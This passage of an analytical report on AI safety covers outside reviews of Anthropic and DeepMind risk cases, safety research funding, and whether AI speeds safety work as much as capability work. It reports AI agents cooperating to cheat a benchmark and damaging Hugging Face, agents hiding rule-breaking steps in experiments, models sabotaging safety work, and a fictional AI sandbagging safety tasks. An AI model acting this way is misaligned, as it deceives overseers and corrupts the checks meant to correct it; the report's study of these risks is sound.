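The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the list. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to cheat on a benchmark, and most of the damage was incidental to that aim. Their conduct easily fits the definition of misalignment, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight pathways. This suggests that people who imagine how AI systems will misbehave tend to picture systems that do harm more deliberately than those seen so far. It doesn't prove that a catastrophic pathway is missing, because the attack was not a catastrophe.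 Anthropic had little chance to learn from the attack, which came only days before the report's cut-off date of 15 July.

### METR's agreement and its doubts

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's ratings but criticised the arguments for them. In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low as of February, but did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion.

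The misalignment section of the August report got a similar response. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote for METR that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

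Low risk that depends on limited capabilities does not last as models become more capable, whereas safety that came from successful training might carry over to a successor trained the same way. Anthropic has released several stronger models since July, so the October conclusion does not automatically apply to them. In a separate November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

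The October review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and its comments led only to small changes in wording and method. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

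Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders cannot yet verify companies' safety claims in any strict sense, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that evidence could clearly disprove. Anthropic's numbered claims are a partial exception, though it is hard to say what observation would refute a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely".

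### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI system could cause severe harm inside the company only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, which roughly means understanding its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model did not have both abilities and so could not cause severe harm in this way. This argument does not require showing that the model has good aims, which would be harder.

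*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the findings of six reviewers from outside DeepMind, who each spent about a day a week for three months checking the safety case and had little contact with the company. They praised the clarity of the argument and the decision to publish it, but they could not tell what "severe harm" meant and had to supply their own definition, with thresholds such as $1 billion in losses or 100 to 1,000 deaths in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

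They objected mainly to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone hiding it.

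The second example is weaker than the first, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' financial threshold. Both examples were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about AI systems that pursue hidden aims. But if a careless person can do billions of dollars of damage with one change, a system trying to do damage might also need only one, and would not have to stay hidden for long afterwards. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers found that it supported this assumption with an intuitive comparison and no worked examples.

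They advise anyone who reviews a safety case to make a separate list of pathways, compare it with the developer's, and work out what the differences would mean. Their own list included pathways in which nobody intends harm. In one, a company comes to rely too much on AI and lets its safety work decline, which leaves it exposed to a later model. They concluded that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm without any misalignment. Anthropic's August threat model leaves out that kind of failure, and a reviewer who started from its eight pathways would miss it too.

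The reviewers also wanted the safety case to explain when it would stop being valid. It relied on the model lacking situational awareness and stealth, but DeepMind was working to improve situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth, because they make an AI product more useful. The review took about four person-months, and by the time the reviewers published it in April 2026, Google had newer models. A list of pathways may stay useful for longer than a verdict on one model, because reviewers can check the next model against it without starting again.

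## How much effort goes to safety research, and on which pathways

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took a tiny amount of work compared with building a frontier model. The total amount of safety research is harder to measure. Estimates based on papers, money, staff and computing power (compute) differ widely, partly because people define safety differently.

### Papers

The broadest count comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. It found about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Yearly output grew by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew. Semafor had reported the same 2% share from an earlier ETO count.

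More recent data give a similar share. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024. That is 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety would then make up just under 3% of AI research. This is not good evidence that the share has risen, because the inputs are rounded and ETO had changed its underlying data.

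ETO identifies safety articles using software trained to imitate its staff's judgements. It defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real conditions. A study of racial bias in credit scoring counts, although it has little to do with catastrophe. But the definition excludes indirect effects. ETO says, for example, that an article on how AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government would not count. Much of the research on gradual disempowerment would therefore be missing.

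The share is higher at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting this year's NeurIPS, based on a language model's sorting of papers by title and abstract. This count defines safety more narrowly than ETO does, leaving out fairness and general reliability. The conferences attract many of the people who develop AI methods, while ETO's total also includes work by people who apply AI to medicine or farming. The 8.3% is therefore probably a better guide to interest in safety among people who could work on frontier models, but it misses the many safety studies that appear only as reports or blog posts.

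For China, the best count is by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. It found 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of nearly 15 a month. Over the same two years, the number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28, of which 20 are at universities. Researchers often rush to finish papers before a conference deadline, which can inflate a single month's count, but this can't explain all of a near-quadrupling.

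Concordia's count also suggests how much the definition of safety matters. ETO's data include 6,772 safety articles with Chinese authors for 2019 to 2024, an average of 94 a month. Concordia found about 15 frontier safety papers a month in early 2024, when ETO's monthly figure was probably well above its average. Frontier safety may therefore have been less than a sixth of what ETO counts as safety. If that were true worldwide, ETO's 2% would shrink to about 0.3%.

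Companies' publications are a poor measure of how much effort they put into safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers as safety research or not, based on their titles. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Anthropic may have cut back on safety research, or it may have started publishing more about its products. The method counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project and misses unpublished research.

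The same problem affects counts of safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine had results published at or before launch. Because the companies may have run other tests privately, the 3.6% figure is better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how much testing takes place.

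### Money and people

Philanthropists pay for much of the safety work outside companies. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its AI teams said they expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from their main donor alone (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Rough public figures for the main funders add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, compared with about $550 million in 2025. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and several of the figures are guesses. The total also covers training courses, policy work and campaigns, so the amount for research is smaller.

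A shortage of people who can assess projects may now limit the field more than a shortage of money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. According to lukeprog, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually wait another year. The writer Scott Alexander objected in a comment that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million each. lukeprog replied that some groups want a wider range of funders, some are waiting for a review, and some could use more money but not well enough to justify a grant. Hiring more grantmakers would not remove the last reason, because it is a judgement about quality.

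Much of the future funding for safety research depends on the companies that the researchers study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their valuations. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A fall in AI share prices could cut such grants just when financial pressure gave companies more reason to skimp on safety.

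Government funding is smaller and harder to add up. In 2025, the UK's AISI, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, reported an annual budget of £66 million. It also launched a fund for outside research on alignment, initially worth £15 million.

These sums are small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic spread the lower figure evenly over ten years, it would spend about 30 times as much each year as the main philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research, because some of the compute will serve customers and Anthropic also funds safety research.

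Headcounts are no more precise. A commenter on lukeprog's post extended a September 2025 estimate and got about 1,400 full-time workers in AI safety by May 2026. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low, because the original estimate had missed staff at AI companies and academics whose work is relevant. The total includes people in policy as well as researchers, and nobody has published a matching count of people working on capabilities.

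Far fewer people look for serious misalignment in any one company's models. In its February risk report, Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers were looking for it in Claude at any given time. It based this on rough signs, such as more than 900 posts in a year that mentioned Claude on LessWrong, a forum where safety researchers discuss their work. Anthropic acknowledged that these signs overstate the amount of directly relevant work.

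### Compute and OpenAI's 20% pledge

Compute may be the most useful measure of safety effort, because researchers need it to train models and run large experiments, and capability teams want the same chips. It is also the measure with the least public data. No leading developer appears to publish the share of its compute, staff or budget that goes to safety.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, illustrates why financial disclosure does not show how much a company spends on safety research. American accounting rules require a company to report the cost of what it sells separately from its research and development spending, which normally includes compute for training and experiments but not compute that serves paying customers. The rules do not require a company to divide its research by purpose, so an experiment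 to make Claude better at coding and one to find out whether it sabotages code can be part of the same total. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety, so it may be telling investors less about its willingness than it could.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise did not cover compute acquired later, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2% of the new total.

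The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not publish figures that would confirm or refute this. The pledge had no yearly schedule, no definition of what would count and no outside check, so even a company trying to keep it could have delayed providing most of the compute until the end. Later proposals for a fixed share of compute have to address the same gaps.

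### How developers choose what to study

The total effort matters less if most of it goes to the wrong pathways. Two developers have explained how they choose which risks to focus on. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet all five criteria before the company commits to tracking it with regular tests and safeguards. Anthropic lists its criteria in an appendix to the February risk report and weighs them against each other.

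| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High potential damage, with no fixed figure |
| Likelihood | There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm | High likelihood, considered together with damage |
| What AI adds | The harm is not possible in the same way with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | AI has a clear role beyond other technologies and background conditions |
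| Measurement | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | Not a criterion |
| Timing | The harm is immediate or cannot be remedied | Higher priority if early warnings are hard to get and act on |
| History | Not a criterion | Lower priority for attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless AI is likely to change that |
| Other benefits | Not a criterion | Higher priority if the work would help with other threats |

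OpenAI tracks three categories that meet its criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It also studies five "research categories" that it does not think meet all the criteria yet, including AI systems that copy themselves and ones that undermine safeguards. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 version but moved it to its ordinary usage rules in 2025.

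Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, which can favour unlikely events. A 0.1% chance of a billion deaths has an expected toll of a million, compared with 500 for a 50% chance of a thousand deaths. Anthropic includes sabotage based on its other criteria. If sabotage makes a global catastrophe 50% more likely, Anthropic counts it as about half as harmful as the catastrophe itself. It also expects that working on sabotage now will give it practice with problems it will meet later.

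Anthropic keeps the list short because it expects that concentrating on a few risks will produce stronger safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that some of those safeguards will work against other risks too. This makes sense for safeguards that take years to build, such as filters for biology questions. The company also has separate teams for subjects outside the list, such as jobs, elections and child safety, but their work does not lead to a rating of catastrophic risk.

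A meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced a much longer list of priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its priorities overlap heavily with the companies' lists on cyberattacks, biological weapons and oversight of AI that helps to develop AI, but they also include child sexual abuse material, harm to users' mental health, the reliability of agents at work, and models whose weights anyone can download.

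The difference is partly explained by the document's purpose. The companies are deciding which of their own models need stricter safeguards, while the consensus is meant to guide funders and governments. Its purpose did not require choosing between its areas, and it gives no ranking or budget for them, so a funder with $10 million could find support in it for almost any project on technical safety. It is more useful on what kind of work each area needs. For child safety, for example, Casper and Mindermann consider the science fairly mature and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards, so more research money would do little there.

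### What the short lists leave out

Power centralisation and competitive dynamics were among the five highest-ranked risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, but neither has its own category in OpenAI's framework or Anthropic's February report. Anthropic comes closest, because its threat model for automated research covers disruptions to the balance of power. Both companies compete with other developers, which makes competition an awkward subject for them.

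Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their work, shows how the criteria in OpenAI's framework exclude structural risks. It could easily do enough harm to qualify, and the harm might be impossible to reverse. But OpenAI also requires a test of a model's abilities that closely tracks the harm. No such test exists, because the risk depends on the country where the model is used, and testers examine only the model. A model could get the same score in a country that taxes AI profits and protects its citizens' influence as in one that does not, even though the risk would differ.

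Anthropic does not require a test, so it has more room to include gradual disempowerment. Two of its criteria still count against including it, because earlier waves of automation did not leave most people powerless and a decline over decades ought to give plenty of warning. Kulveit and colleagues answer both points, and Anthropic's criteria allow for such answers, so leaving the subject out is a judgement about evidence and not an automatic result of the criteria.

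Requiring that risks be measurable also tends to preserve existing gaps in research. Researchers have built many tests for hacking and biology, so those risks qualify for more attention, which leads to better tests. Risks that nobody can measure yet don't qualify, so fewer people try to measure them. OpenAI's research categories partly remedy this, but all five concern what a model can do, so they don't help with risks that arise from how society uses many models.

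The conference papers show a similar pattern. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, nearly half are about either interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) or training models to behave well. Only 45 are about safety when several AI systems interact, and 26 are about policy and governance, though policy researchers usually publish elsewhere. Only three are about biological risk, but companies clearly don't neglect the subject, and researchers have good reasons to keep some of that work private. The shortage of papers on interacting systems is more worrying, because the subject is technical, suits these conferences, and was central to the Hugging Face attack.

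Companies also publish little about harm in everyday use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of company papers covered high-stakes subjects, including persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The figure for academic papers was 6%, so commercial incentives probably do not fully explain the low share.

Other institutions that give more weight to likelihood can set quite different priorities. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that a major state-linked Chinese think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of advanced AI but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Ranked by expected damage, the same risk could still be near the top. Views in China may be changing, as the newsletter series lists a September 2026 briefing on the country's AI regulator raising concerns about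 loss of control.

A short list is a reasonable choice for one developer, which knows its own models better than anyone else and has little special knowledge of labour markets or constitutions. It works less well when several developers use similar criteria, because they leave out much the same things. The Singapore Consensus partly fills the gap with a new main area called "societal resilience", which covers monitoring AI in use, responding to incidents and building infrastructure for agents. But these measures mostly prepare for failures and misuse, and would do little about a slow shift of power that involves neither.

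## Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research

Devoting a generous share of effort to safety may not be enough if AI helps capability research more than safety research. In recursive self-improvement, a model writes code and runs experiments for the people building its successor, and the successor arrives sooner and helps even more. This loop can begin long before AI can do research without people. Researchers use up the easier ideas first, so the loop accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

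For catastrophic risk, the gap between the speeds of capability research and safety research matters more than either speed alone. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 12 months, and safety researchers need all 12 to understand it and fix its faults. If AI then makes capability research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, a new generation arrives every four months, but in that time safety researchers complete only eight of the 12 months' worth of work they need to do.

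| Capability research | Safety research | Safety work needed in a year | Safety work done | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Old pace | 12 months' worth | 12 months' worth | 100% |
| 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 36 | 24 | 67% |
| 1.5 times as fast | Old pace | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 120 | 120 | 100% |

The table makes very fast progress look safer than it is, because some safety work cannot speed up much. For example, the volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and faster analysis of their results by an AI model would not have shortened that. Lawmakers would also have a tenth of the time to react to each generation of models. The table also holds the amount of safety work needed per generation constant, although models that recognise tests probably need more.

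### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most detailed public evidence on the speed of capability research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models.

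Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
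| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that slow progress before late 2025 could make the later pace look more unusual than it was.

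METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. People still do the most important parts of the research, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

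Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry for anyone who wants progress to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

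The study also lacks a finding on how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, an omission that matters more for comparing the speed of the two kinds of research. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence on how fast capabilities are improving, but almost none on whether safety research is keeping up.

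### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. That announcement was partly a forecast, because Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from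 current ones.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than twofold. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises her guess to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find.

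In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's guess. But the polls are poor evidence. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly for its small sample and how it framed its questions. The tenfold figure depends on how the calculation weights labour and compute. If labour mattered more than compute, a smaller speed-up of researchers would produce the same progress.

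### Where agents help and where they fail

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human time. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

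OpenAI's November follow-up estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help by October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. In September, OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. It did not separate safety work from capability work, so this breakdown doesn't show whether agents help one more than the other.

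Large gains on some tasks can produce modest gains overall. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time. If AI made the coding instantaneous but left the rest of the work on each project unchanged, the researcher would finish only twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR uses similar reasoning to estimate research speed from code output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The same limit applies to safety research, where the slow part may be deciding what a result means.

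Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure part of that slow work. They gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so coding skill made no difference. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

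The quality of the models' final results did not accelerate in the same way. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout, even though the models now reach a good answer much sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. One of the subjects was making models resist hostile prompts, so safety research can benefit from this skill too, at least where results can be clearly scored. Owen reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that early evidence from another test, InnovationEval, suggests AI cannot yet automate AI research.

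### Agents that do safety research

Experiments with AI doing safety research have mostly used problems with a known answer or a score. In July 2025, Anthropic described AI agents that audited models in which researchers had planted a flaw. In one test, a single agent found the flaw 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many such investigations. The researchers could easily check the answers because they knew what they had planted, but nobody would know this about a flaw that arose by itself.

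A larger experiment had agents fix faults as well as find them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and flattery of users. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the result with the others, repeating these steps for up to 48 hours.

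The team went to some trouble to check that the improvements were real:

- The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once without seeing the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks.
- Each agent wrote up its method before seeing any result, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code.
- The team tested the methods on another benchmark that the agents did not know about, in simulated conversations and on larger models.

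On all ten problems, the leading method improved the model's score on the unknown benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to new tests, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

The agents' methods also did better than proposals from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On the seven problems with human proposals, the agents overtook the best proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. At the paper's rate of about $4 per agent-hour, five agents working that long would cost roughly $130 in model use, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The comparison favours the agents because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of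 about 150. They suggest that people choose the tests and refine the most promising methods that agents find.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research on faults that researchers already know how to measure, but weaker evidence that it can speed up research on preventing catastrophe. Most of the models had between two and seven billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. A benchmark for deception may detect a model that gives false answers under pressure, but it could miss one that behaves well for months until it has an opportunity to cause harm.

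### Research that has no score

Other safety work depends on judgement, for instance about what future systems will do or whether a model means to deceive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could judge which of two safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers rated proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals on which people had strong and fairly clear preferences.

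The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgments 60% of the time, while the team estimated that another researcher would agree with them 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and almost all the models' scores were statistically close to that. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals written for different research questions.

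A model beat the experts in TasteVal, but comparing that result with Baig and colleagues' doesn't show that AI is better at capability research, because the two studies measured different things. TasteVal scored experiments by their results, while Baig and colleagues scored judgements by agreement with people before anyone had done the research. A fair comparison would also ask models to judge proposals for capability research, and they might do just as badly. Human agreement is also an imperfect standard, since the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion and without any filtering for confidence. If experts agree so little about what is worth doing, it will be hard to train or test an AI model to judge this better.

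Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. On a Redwood Research benchmark of more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models are on course to match human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. This suggests that AI will eventually help with such work, but the delay is still a concern. If capabilities kept improving at twice the old rate, two years would bring four years' worth of progress before the help arrived.

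Safety research could still gain more than capability research in some areas, because parts of it need less compute. In Cotra's model, making labour ten times faster multiplies output by about 3.2 when labour and compute matter equally. If labour had a weight of 80%, as it might in research that is mostly reading and reasoning, the same speedup would multiply output by 6.3. But if AI made this labour only three times faster because it was poor at judgement, output would grow by a factor of just 2.4. The weights are invented, but they show why needing less compute does not alone guarantee that safety research will keep up.

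### Whether the helpers can be trusted

In 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. In 2025, Carlsmith argued for directing large amounts of AI labour at safety as AI improves. He favoured starting with experimental work, which people can check much as they check other sciences, and using the results to make progress on more conceptual questions. OpenAI still expects an automated AI researcher to also work on alignment, but says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

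*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets out how such a plan would work. People and one generation of AI agents research how to align the next generation. They then estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming, where scheming means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. If that probability is high enough, the new generation takes over more of the work. The plan works only if the first agents are not scheming, and its supporters hope that each step up in capability will be small enough for the existing agents to handle.

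Errors could build up from one generation to the next. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of going well, ten in a row would have about a 60% chance of all going well. That figure is too pessimistic if people can detect a bad handover and go back, but they might not detect it. Developers usually notice a faulty method for making models more capable because the resulting model is disappointing, whereas a faulty argument that a model is safe may produce no warning until the model does something harmful.

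A misaligned AI helping with safety research could exploit that difference. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a company assigns a misaligned AI called Agent-4 to align its successor, Agent-5. Staff become suspicious when Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks after they add random noise to its reasoning, as if it had been devoting some of that reasoning to doing them badly. The scenario is fictional, but the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues taught to cheat sometimes tried to sabotage safety work.

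Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some support to both sides. They detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to hide steps that broke the rules. They excluded those runs, and their checks worked well enough that the resulting methods held up in new tests. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating they caught, on problems chosen partly because success was measurable. For a question such as whether a new model is scheming, there may be no benchmark the AI hasn't seen that could show its answer is wrong.

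## Arguments for and against putting safety research first

Safety research may fall behind capability research. One response is to give safety research priority, which 70% of AI researchers favoured to some degree in the 2023 survey. A government or company could give safety research more money, people and computing power, or it could hold capability research back until safety catches up. Several of the strongest objections apply only to the second option, so someone can accept them and still want much more safety research.

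### Harms that nobody can undo

Engineers usually make a technology safer by learning from its failures. For example, investigators worked out why aircraft crashed, and later aircraft crashed less often. This process can't correct a failure that leaves nobody able to respond, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The case for putting safety research first also depends on such a failure having more than a negligible chance of happening, and on research being able to reduce that chance in advance.

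Information about a risk is worth more when it could prevent a mistake that nobody can reverse. Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 units and a 10% chance of doing damage worth 1,000. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of −10. If a study that uses resources worth 5 units would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous, doing the study first and releasing the system only if it is safe has an expected value of 85. But if people could limit the damage to 50 units by switching the system off, immediate release would also have an expected value of 85, and the study would bring no net gain.

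The best reply to the argument from irreversibility is that waiting also does irreversible harm. Someone who dies before AI helps find a cure can't be saved later, and a temporary halt could become permanent, one of the dangers the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Setting priorities also requires some estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because people can imagine a way for almost any technology to cause extinction.

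This argument works well against an indefinite halt but less well against research, which closes off few options. *Radical Optionality* argues for keeping options open. Its assumptions include a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, deep uncertainty about what it will do, and an inevitable need for some government oversight. The disagreement is mostly about how to act when nobody knows the odds, and people who agree on every fact can still differ over how much to give up to reduce the risk.

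### Who pays for safety and who benefits

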